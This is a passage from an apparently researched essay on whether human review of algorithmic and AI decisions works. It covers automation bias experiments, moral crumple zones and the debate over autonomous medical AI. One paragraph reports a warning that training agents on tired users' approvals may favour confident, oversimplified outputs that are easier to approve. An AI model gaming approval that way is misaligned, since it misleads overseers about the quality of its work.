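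Deskilling may also be the wrong word. In a letter printed under the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed "skill reallocation": doctors may spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this harmless as long as institutions preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. Human review depends on those same abilities. The Polish study did not test whether doctors noticed the software's mistakes, so it provides only indirect evidence on that question.

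### When approvals count as proof

Once human review has weakened, the institution's records may not show it. Suppose the reviewers in the benefits office used to catch nine of the 12 mistakes a day and now catch three. The log shows corrections falling from nine to three, which could look as if the software had improved, but the number of mistakes that get through has risen from three to nine. As Naito notes, institutions respond to the errors they observe, and weaker review means they observe fewer.

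Approval rates don't reliably show whether review is a formality either, because a careful reviewer also approves nearly everything from an accurate system. According to Green, European and British guidance warns that a decision may count as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the system too often. A manager could meet that standard by telling staff to override more often, even if the extra overrides were wrong. Green advises agencies to improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overrides.

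Developers of AI agents may also use approvals to train their systems or measure success. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that if tired users' approvals count as success, training may favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are easier to approve and harder to judge. They present this feedback loop as a risk, not as something researchers have already observed in full.

### Legitimacy and blame

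Green's charge that oversight legitimises faulty systems rests partly on *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, since the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, it raises the concerns about accuracy and due process that troubled the court.

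Green overstates the contradiction. Judges routinely weigh evidence that informs a decision without settling it, such as a witness's testimony. In practice, though, people often do not notice how much a score has influenced them, so a judge's assurance that it made no difference is weak evidence.

A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows how blame can shift to the officers who relied on a system. Police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

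Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the officers' position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), summarizing Elish's work, explains that the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, while the system itself gets little scrutiny. Elish developed the idea from aviation accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes Elish's observation that no certification covers the interaction between pilot and autopilot. If the autopilot did what its certificate required, only the pilot can officially have failed. Lawsuits may reinforce the pattern, because the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue, according to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023).

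A person in a crumple zone can still be at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver behind the wheel. *What's my role?* (2024) concludes that the driver was blameworthy for failing to monitor the road. It also describes a company under pressure to deliver, where staff felt discouraged from raising safety concerns. The legal response, however, left out the car's manufacturer, the software's developer and the state that had allowed the tests.

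The public does not always blame the nearest person, either. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reviews experiments in which people held humans less responsible as vehicles became more automated. In one, participants assigned more responsibility to manufacturers and the government when a self-driving car crashed than when a human-driven car did. Occupants of fully automated cars still received some blame, though they had no direct control. The risk of a moral crumple zone therefore depends on how courts, employers and investigators handle each case, and famous accidents cannot show how common the problem is.

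The experiment in *Don't blame me* examined how responsible overseers feel. Its 274 participants watched ten videos of an autonomous delivery drone running into trouble and had up to seven seconds to choose a response to each. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI greyed out the ones it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could select six, four, two or one. In the final video, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

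Participants with a single option felt less morally responsible than those with two or six, who felt about equally responsible. The groups did not differ significantly in how responsible they held the developer, so participants with a single option did not shift the blame there. This should worry an institution that relies on fear of blame to keep its reviewers careful.

The AI's restrictions improved accuracy only when they left participants a single option to accept or reject. A designer who wants both safety and a responsible overseer therefore faces a dilemma. Because two options were enough to preserve the feeling of responsibility, a designer might also be tempted to add a meaningless second choice, which the paper warns against. The participants were not trained overseers and nothing real was at stake, so professionals may react differently. The study also measured how responsible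 people felt, not how responsible they were.

### Institutional oversight

Green does not propose removing reviewers and letting algorithms run alone. The proposal is *institutional oversight*, under which an agency must justify a system and its review procedure before using them for high-stakes decisions. The agency starts by asking whether the use is acceptable at all. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, would in Green's view remain unjust however accurate the software became. For the rest, the proper role of the algorithm depends on how trustworthy it is and how much individual discretion the decision needs:

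| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

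An agency that wants to combine people and software must then test the combination. Green recommends laboratory experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with the professionals who will use the system. The agency may go ahead only if the results suggest that the software improves decisions and that staff can do the oversight expected of them. It must also publish its evidence and win approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. After deployment, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the system, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

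Under such a rule, Texas would have had to test the federal citizenship tool before sending its lists to the counties. If the tool failed later, the public could ask why the state had adopted it, not only why a clerk had missed a mistake.

Institutional oversight could become a formality too. A council with a long agenda can approve a report as carelessly as a clerk approves a flag. Tests before deployment are also a poor measure of how review worsens over time, because participants in a short experiment are fresh and know they are being watched. Boredom and lost skill may take months to appear, so much depends on whether the agency keeps monitoring and acts on what it finds.

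### What a weak check is still worth

Defenders of human review can accept much of this criticism and still want to keep the reviewer. A reviewer with three minutes per claim will miss subtle mistakes but may notice an obvious one, such as a file that belongs to a different person. Green acknowledges an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

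A weak check might also deter misuse. An official who wanted to strike political opponents from the voter roll would have to get the list past clerks who could object, refuse or call a reporter. Override logs cannot measure this effect, because when deterrence works there is no bad output to override. Deterrence also depends on clerks being free to refuse, and the Ohio law on noncitizen voters does not let them.

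In the benefits office, the overloaded reviewers still correct three of the software's 12 wrong flags each day. But the software also produces 228 correct flags a day, and if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, wrongly reversing just three of those, a false-override rate of 1.3 per cent, would cancel the benefit.

The value of a weak check also depends on what would happen without it. If the office would use the software anyway, correcting three mistakes a day is better than correcting none. But if legislators allowed the software only because a person would review its output, the office would otherwise have kept its old procedure. The nine mistakes that still get through each day are then a reason to reject the software, unless the old procedure made at least as many. *Loomis* resembles this second case because the court made judicial discretion a condition of using the score. When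 a state has already decided to send a list to a county clerk, the clerk's check may be worth having even if it misses most of the mistakes.

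## The case for full automation where the machine is more accurate

Advocates of full automation would let the machine decide alone where it is more accurate than the person. Their argument predates modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed about 20 studies comparing how well professionals and formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better.

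### Why simple formulas beat experts

Meehl separated gathering data from combining them, a distinction Grove and Lloyd call crucial in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*. An interviewer's impression of a prisoner, for example, is data that a formula can use as a rating from one to five. The dispute is over whether a professional or a fixed rule should then combine the data. Under Meehl's argument, people can therefore still supply observations even where a rule makes the decision.

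Grove, Zald and colleagues later pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average, and substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. According to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote afterwards that no more than 5 per cent of the studies favoured the experts. In many of the rest, the two were about equally accurate, which is still a reason to use the formula if it costs less.

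A formula can beat experts without containing any knowledge they lack, because it gives the same answer to the same file every time. Suppose several doctors estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack. If *B* is the error they share on average, σ<sub>b</sub> the spread between doctors and σ<sub>w</sub> the spread between one doctor's answers on different days, the mean squared error of a single estimate is

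*B*² + σ<sub>b</sub>² + σ<sub>w</sub>².

Suppose the doctors overestimate by 3 percentage points on average, differ from one another with a standard deviation of 6, and vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 4. Their mean squared error is 9 + 36 + 16 = 61, which means a typical error of about 7.8 points. A formula that always returned the doctors' average answer would keep only the shared error of 3 points. Even a crude formula that was off by 7 points on every patient would do better than a single doctor. A hospital could get part of this gain by averaging several doctors' estimates, but that would mean paying several doctors to assess each patient.

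### The JAMA essay

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?", an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They conclude that AI alone will probably become better than physicians aided by AI at taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. Meehl asked whether a person or a formula should make a judgement, and Emanuel and colleagues also question whether a person should check the machine's. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, a physician who corrects it is likely to make care worse.

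Emanuel gave the reason in an interview, Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026): if AI is right 99.9 per cent of the time, physicians who overrule it are more likely to introduce a mistake than to find one. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the physician's catch rate and *f* the false-override rate. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

If the AI is wrong in one case in ten, a physician who catches 80 per cent of its errors can wrongly override almost 9 per cent of its correct answers and still reduce the total number of errors. If it is wrong once in 1,000, the limit falls to 0.08 per cent, or about one correct answer in 1,250. These limits treat all errors as equally harmful. If an uncorrected AI error did 50 times as much harm as a wrongful override, the second limit would rise to 4 per cent. Higher accuracy makes a reviewer harder to justify, but whether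 review is worthwhile still depends on which mistakes the reviewer fixes and which they cause.

Emanuel and colleagues drew on research published since January 2024. The table gives three of their comparisons, as reported in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

| Measure | AI alone | Physicians |
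|---|---|---|
| Median score for diagnostic reasoning on patient cases | 92% (GPT-4) | 76%, using GPT-4 |
| Complex cases in which the correct diagnosis came first | 60% of 377 (ChatGPT o3) | 15.9% of a 302-case subset |
| Appropriate treatment in 159 simulated visits | 90% (Google's AMIE) | 37% |

Only the GPT-4 comparison directly tests the claim about reviewers, because its physicians could use the same AI. The other two support the premise that AI can outperform physicians. In another comparison, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The essay's main evidence for the claim that adding a person lowers accuracy is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI.

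Emanuel and colleagues suggest that medicine could go the way of chess. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005. By 2017 AI alone had surpassed even the best teams of people and programs, which shows that human help can stop being useful. However, chess has fixed rules and undisputed results, so anyone can find out which player is stronger. A patient's outcome may take years to appear, and doctors may disagree about what caused it.

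Most of the essay's evidence comes from simulated cases, and a few recent studies found physicians matching or beating AI, for example in cases with atypical features. Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably done better than physicians. They also acknowledge that robots can't yet perform surgery or deliver babies on their own.

Two of the four also have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* attacked the journal for publishing the essay at all. These interests do not refute the data, but they are a reason to look at how the four chose their studies. According to epocrates, they dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions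 of ChatGPT. That is reasonable given how fast models have improved, but the 92 per cent score also came from an old model, GPT-4.

### From simulated cases to real patients

Eric Topol, a cardiologist, commented that the claim of superiority "remains unproven" because the studies did not take place in real-world medicine. Robert Wachter, a physician who debated the essay with Emanuel and Baker-Butler, agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when given a curated set of facts. But patients often don't know which facts matter. Wachter pointed to an Oxford study in which AI was much worse at diagnosing cases from laypeople's descriptions than from written summaries.

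Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) that the laypeople in the Oxford study were passing on somebody else's symptoms. One described the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache". Emanuel and Baker-Butler preferred a study of 461 real visits, in which AI questioned patients by online chat and then recommended treatment. Physicians who saw the patients and had access to the AI's advice made worse recommendations than the AI did.

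This is the most relevant evidence in the dispute, but it covers a narrow range of medicine. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that the patients had simple complaints, mainly respiratory or urinary, and that the physicians who judged the recommendations were not blinded. In 21 per cent of cases, the AI's confidence was too low for it to make a recommendation, so someone else had to treat those patients. The treating physicians had access to the AI's recommendations but may not have read them.

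Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, objects that better performance on a measurable step may not make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, in which AI decision support improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. Clinicians in that trial made the decisions with AI's help, so it cannot show what AI would have achieved alone, and an advocate of automation might even count it as another case in which combining humans and AI gave disappointing results.

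### Algorithm aversion

Emanuel and colleagues attribute the weakness of hybrids partly to deskilling and partly to algorithm aversion. They say this aversion appears in about 75 per cent of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts. The original experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues isolated one cause of it. In the first, 361 people played a business school admissions officer and predicted how real past students had ranked among their classmates, using information such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

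Before the main task, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were. Another group saw the model's results, a third did both and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's for the next ten students would determine a bonus of up to $10. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. This was also true when they chose between the model and another participant's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

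The model was more accurate than the people in all five studies, so choosing the human forecasts meant accepting larger errors. But the laboratory participants were 21 to 24 years old on average and had no professional experience to defend. They also made a single choice covering ten cases, whereas a reviewer can accept one output and reject the next. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. An institution could therefore win experts' cooperation by allowing small adjustments, while limiting the damage they can do.

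Practising experts also discount AI, though for more complicated reasons. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians. Each read six invented cases of a suspected urinary tract infection, estimated the chance of infection, received a positive or negative test result, and estimated the chance again. Some physicians, chosen at random, were told that the result came from a dipstick, a familiar urine test, and the others that it came from a hypothetical AI tool. Both tests detected 80 per cent of infections (their sensitivity) and correctly cleared 60 per cent of uninfected patients (their specificity).

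By Bayes' rule, a positive result should multiply the odds of infection by 0.8/0.4 = 2, and a negative one should multiply them by 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. A physician who starts at 50 per cent should therefore move to 67 or 25 per cent. Physicians with the dipstick came close to these figures. The paper's estimates imply that those with the AI would move to about 65 or 35 per cent, so they gave its positive results nearly full weight but its negative results too little. Overall, they changed their estimates by 41 per cent less than physicians with the dipstick. About a third barely reacted to the AI in most cases, compared with 7 per cent for the dipstick.

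Because the physicians were sceptical of the AI, they were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. When they had both results, they made the opposite mistake and gave the dipstick too much weight, counting it as new evidence even when they saw a reminder on every screen that the AI had already taken it into account.

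None of this is algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because the AI was no more accurate than the dipstick. The patients were invented and had no true diagnosis, so the experiment cannot show how many errors the physicians made. Huang and colleagues suggest that the physicians had learned to interpret a negative dipstick in medical training but had never been taught to interpret the new tool. If so, training might solve part of the problem, and a clinic should try it before removing the physician.

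### The price of review

Human review takes time even when the reviewer makes no mistakes. In a randomised trial cited in the JAMA essay, patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it in the usual way. The trial had no group in which physicians approved the AI's changes, so it doesn't show how much of the time saved would be lost if they had to.

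As the machine becomes more accurate, reviewers spend more time finding each mistake. In the benefits office described earlier, a proper check took 12 minutes. Checking all 240 flags a day would take 48 hours of staff time, or four hours for each of the 12 mistakes. If only one flag in 500 were wrong, finding each mistake would take 100 hours. The office might help more claimants by spending that time on appeals.

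Selective overrides also lead to unequal treatment. Two Danish patients with the same symptoms and the same AI result could leave with different prescriptions because one physician uses the tool and the other ignores it. The patients couldn't know which kind of physician they had. Overrides can also reflect prejudice, as they did among the American judges in Green's review. Full automation removes this kind of inequality, but any bias in the system then affects everyone.

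### Three conditions for removing the reviewer

An institution can show that a machine is more accurate only if the institution eventually learns the right answers. Conditions must also stay stable enough for past accuracy to predict future accuracy. And the institution must have tested the machine on the actual task and compared it with the people who would otherwise do that task, including people who use the machine's advice.

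Diagnosing urinary infections comes close to meeting all three conditions. A laboratory culture settles most cases within two to four days, and the infection is common, so a clinic could run an AI alongside its doctors without showing them its output, then compare the results. Credit scoring is harder, since a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Counties could often check the federal citizenship tool's results against documents, and in Boone County the tool was not accurate enough.

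Some advocates want to change the law before anyone has produced such measurements. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has drafted a bill that would let American states license companies to diagnose and treat patients with fully autonomous AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that a company would start with a two-year provisional licence and graduate from it once its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state didn't decide within 90 days, the company would automatically get the provisional licence on the basis of its own sworn statement. AI could therefore treat patients before anyone outside the company had verified its accuracy, and it would never have to outperform a physician who uses AI. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho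 and Iowa.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a more cautious procedure. A hospital would grant the AI authority separately for each task, based on evidence from the setting where it will work, and would reduce or suspend that authority when the conditions supporting it no longer hold. This proposal fits the three conditions much better, but it still needs independent testing.

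### An election call and a reactor design

When a news organisation calls an election, it announces a winner before officials have finished counting. Its calls can be checked against certified results, which are reliable and arrive within weeks, and a national election provides hundreds of races on which to score a system. But a system's past accuracy may not carry over, because the share of people voting by post and the order in which counties report can change between elections. Most races are also lopsided, so a system could be right 99 per cent of the time and still have little record in close contests, where a wrong call would do the most damage. That record could justify automating the easy calls but not the close ones.

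Accuracy is much harder to demonstrate for a new reactor design. If a regulator wants the chance of a serious accident to be below one in 100,000 per year of operation, showing this from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 300,000 reactor-years without an accident, and a new design has no operating history. Data from past reactors cannot fully make up for this, because the regulator needs to know about the features that are new. Engineers can still test software on narrower tasks with checkable answers, such as predicting the temperature in a test rig. Success there could justify automating the calculation, but it would not show that the machine is better than human experts at judging whether the whole design is safe.

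An advocate of automation can fairly reply that nobody has measured the human experts on that judgement either, so a regulator cannot defend human review of a new design just by asserting that people are more accurate. The decision then depends more on questions such as who will answer for a mistake and whether anyone can undo it.

### The defenders' reply

Many defenders of human review no longer base their argument on accuracy. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes an article by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, who accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They argue that, however accurate AI becomes, a clinician must still weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a treatment and take responsibility for the outcome. The Cicero Institute's bill would partly answer this argument by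 creating a provider–patient relationship between the patient and the AI service. That might allow an injured patient to sue the company, but it would not ensure that a person had considered their case.

In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Some patients might, if they knew that it made fewer mistakes. Wachter makes a stronger argument that physicians do much besides diagnosing and choosing treatments, and that patients may still value this other work as AI improves. Emanuel and Baker-Butler doubt that it would make up for the accuracy lost by keeping physicians involved. But a hospital could keep physicians for that work without letting them override a more accurate diagnosis.

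Emanuel concedes one practical need for human skill, for when a power cut or cyberattack takes a hospital's computers offline and doctors have to work without AI. Those doctors will need regular practice on real cases, so even a hospital that automated a task completely would have to keep giving some of that work to people.

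## Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Emanuel's argument for removing the reviewer depends on how many of a machine's mistakes the reviewer corrects and how many of its correct outputs the reviewer makes wrong. Researchers can seldom get either number from ordinary records, because nobody has marked which outputs were wrong. Instead, they choose a task with known answers, give people advice with deliberate mistakes in it, and count how often people follow the advice.

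### Early experiments with pilots and radiologists

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) compared people who had a computer's help with people who did not. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator with instruments, and half also had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Students who relied on it often missed problems it failed to announce (omission errors) and followed recommendations that the instruments contradicted (commission errors). Students with only the instruments responded to problems far more often.

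In the report to NASA, Skitka described a comparison in which people with and without the aid faced the same events, and concluded that the omissions came from having the aid and not from a general tendency towards complacency. People with the aid did modestly better on the events it handled correctly. The comparison is less informative about commission errors, because people without the aid had no recommendations to follow. The task was also simulated, so nothing real was at risk.

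Professional pilots make such errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised displays fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other evidence more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Afterwards, pilots tended to remember seeing cues that they had expected but that had not been there. A reviewer who sincerely reports having checked the evidence may therefore be wrong, which is a problem for any audit that relies on reviewers' own accounts.

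Researchers usually studied complacency and automation bias separately until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed both sets of studies and proposed a common explanation based on attention. Complacency appears when people do several things at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. On this account, an election clerk would check flags less carefully while also running early voting. Reviewers with nothing else to do can also err, since participants in the more recent experiments had a single task and still followed wrong advice.

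In one of those experiments, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

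Sánchez reports that when the AI's suggestions were correct, readers at all three levels of experience rated 80 to 82 per cent of the images correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8 per cent correctly, moderately experienced readers 24.8 per cent and very experienced readers 45.5 per cent. Even the most experienced group therefore missed more than half of the AI's mistakes. Confidence may explain part of the difference between the groups. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*, the inexperienced radiologists gave median scores of 9 out of 10 for the AI's accuracy and 2 for their own skill.

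Sánchez cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. Its error rate of 30 per cent in the main part of the experiment was also high for a product that a hospital might buy. But a lower error rate would not necessarily make readers more alert, since they can become complacent when the AI makes fewer mistakes.

### Recent trials

Training is an obvious remedy. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All had already completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group received the unaltered recommendations. For the other group,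 the researchers planted errors in three of the six.

Three physicians who did not know each participant's group scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participants with unaltered advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and those with flawed advice 73.3 per cent.

Accounts of this trial can differ on the size of the effect because the researchers measured two outcomes and compared the groups in two ways. For the overall score, the unadjusted difference was 11.6 percentage points and the adjusted estimate was 14.0 (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For whether the physician's first choice of diagnosis was right, the unadjusted difference was 14.4 points (90.5 against 76.1 per cent) and the adjusted estimate was 18.3.

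Patel, in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, made a more serious mistake by calling the 14 points a reduction "from AI exposure", when both groups had the AI. The trial measured how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with correct advice. It cannot show whether they would have done better without AI advice.

The averages also understate how much a wrong recommendation misled the physicians who read it. The group given flawed advice still received correct recommendations for three of its six patients. If the planted errors affected only the other three, the adjusted loss on those patients was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 30 per cent of participants did not consult ChatGPT at all, so the loss among those who did was probably even larger.

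Qazi and colleagues showed that physicians were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training, at least with written cases and serious errors in half of the recommendations. Patel concluded that the problem is not one of education, but the trial doesn't support such a strong claim, because every participant had taken the course and an untrained group might have done worse.

Reviewers may also have to notice when a system that used to work has begun to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated such a failure in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in its developers' tests. In fact, the researchers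 had set its answers by hand to be right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra clue.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81.5 per cent in the first block to 58.3 per cent in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so every correct answer there was an override, and the physicians caught 58.3 per cent of the AI's mistakes. Random guessing would have caught 50 per cent. In the first block, the physicians were less accurate than the AI. To score 81.5 per cent, they must have wrongly overridden between 10 and 21 per cent of its correct answers, depending on how many of them caught its one mistake.

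Half of the physicians had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their own. This group was no more accurate overall, though judging first should have made bad advice easier to resist. In the last block it was less accurate, at 52.1 per cent against 64.6 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The accuracy of the group's initial answers did not decline significantly from block to block, so its members could still tell the sounds apart. From the second block on, their initial answers were more accurate than their final ones, because they were giving up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones.

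On any single sound, this could be a reasonable thing to do. Suppose a physician who is right 80 per cent of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 96 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The odds that the AI is the one that is right are

(0.96 × 0.20) : (0.04 × 0.80) = 6 : 1.

Frequent disagreement with the AI should have warned the physicians. A physician would disagree with it on about two sounds in ten if both accuracy figures were true, but on eight in ten if the AI were always wrong. Yet only six of the 48 participants reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, and the number rose to only 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, since their confidence in their initial answers fell earlier than their trust in the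 system.

Every participant heard the blocks in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline, although the steady initial answers make that less likely. The last block is also hard to interpret because the AI's errors and the mismatched pictures appeared together. Real faults may be subtler or intermittent, and a clinician could usually examine the patient.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 online workers with no special expertise checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Workers saw each table with the extracted figure and the rules for deciding whether the figure was correct. Each worker checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, of which four were wrong. The researchers randomly varied whether the first three figures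 were all correct or all wrong, whether workers had to enter the correct value when they rejected a figure, and whether the most accurate 10 per cent would earn a bonus.

Workers who had to enter the correct value rejected fewer figures. They missed more mistakes but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was no lower. It was 68 per cent with the requirement and 66 per cent without it, and the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for the workers' characteristics. Neither the bonus nor the first three figures had a clear effect. Three correct outputs may be too few to make a reviewer complacent, so this result does not rule out reviewers becoming less vigilant over months.

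The kind of mistake mattered far more. Workers caught 82 per cent of mistyped or invented numbers and about 77 per cent of numbers taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31 per cent of those that were wrong under the rules. Seventy-nine per cent of workers also wrongly rejected a figure whose correctness depended on the difference between two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Because nobody did the task without the AI's figures, the experiment cannot separate automation bias from the difficulty of reading the tables.

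### Whether the bias is specific to machines

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, an objection that applies to most of these experiments. A physician may adopt a colleague's mistaken diagnosis from a referral letter just as readily as one from a chatbot. If so, "automation bias" is a misleading name for an ordinary weakness in human judgement.

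Suitable control groups could separate the two explanations. Let *E*<sub>0</sub> be the average error of people who work without advice, *E*<sub>H</sub> the average error of people who get wrong advice from a person, and *E*<sub>M</sub> the average error of people who get the same wrong advice from a machine. The harm done by the machine's advice is then

*E*<sub>M</sub> − *E*<sub>0</sub> = (*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>0</sub>) + (*E*<sub>M</sub> − *E*<sub>H</sub>).

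The first bracket is the effect of wrong advice in general, and the second is any further effect of the advice coming from a machine. Measuring the second requires a group that receives the same wrong advice attributed to a person. The trial by Qazi and colleagues had no such group, because its control group received correct advice from the same AI. Schlicker and colleagues collected initial answers, which provide *E*<sub>0</sub>, but nobody in their trial got advice from a person.

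Skitka claimed that automation bias is unique to automated settings, citing the fact that people without the aid made fewer omissions. But those people had no assistant at all, and a human co-pilot who usually announced problems and then missed one might have caused the same lapse.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw one student's five answers, already marked right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was always wrong, because the student had either four right answers, which deserved an 8, or only one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggestion came from either a colleague or an algorithm. They then asked the teacher for a grade and measured how far it was from the one the work deserved.

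| Suggested grade of 5 | Average distance from the fair grade, suggestion from a colleague | Average distance from the fair grade, suggestion from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (the work deserved 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (the work deserved 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an algorithm. The raw averages differ by about 14 per cent, while the paper's headline figure of 22 per cent comes from an adjusted difference of 0.30 points. When the suggestion was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference, so the study found some deference specific to machines, but only towards harsh suggestions.

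The same results show that most of the teachers' error had nothing to do with the algorithm. A teacher who left the harsh grade unchanged would have been three points off. On average, teachers corrected 54 per cent of that error when the suggestion came from a colleague and 47 per cent when it came from an algorithm. This supports the objection by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu but does not prove it, because no teachers graded the work without a suggestion, and some might have given it less than 8 anyway.

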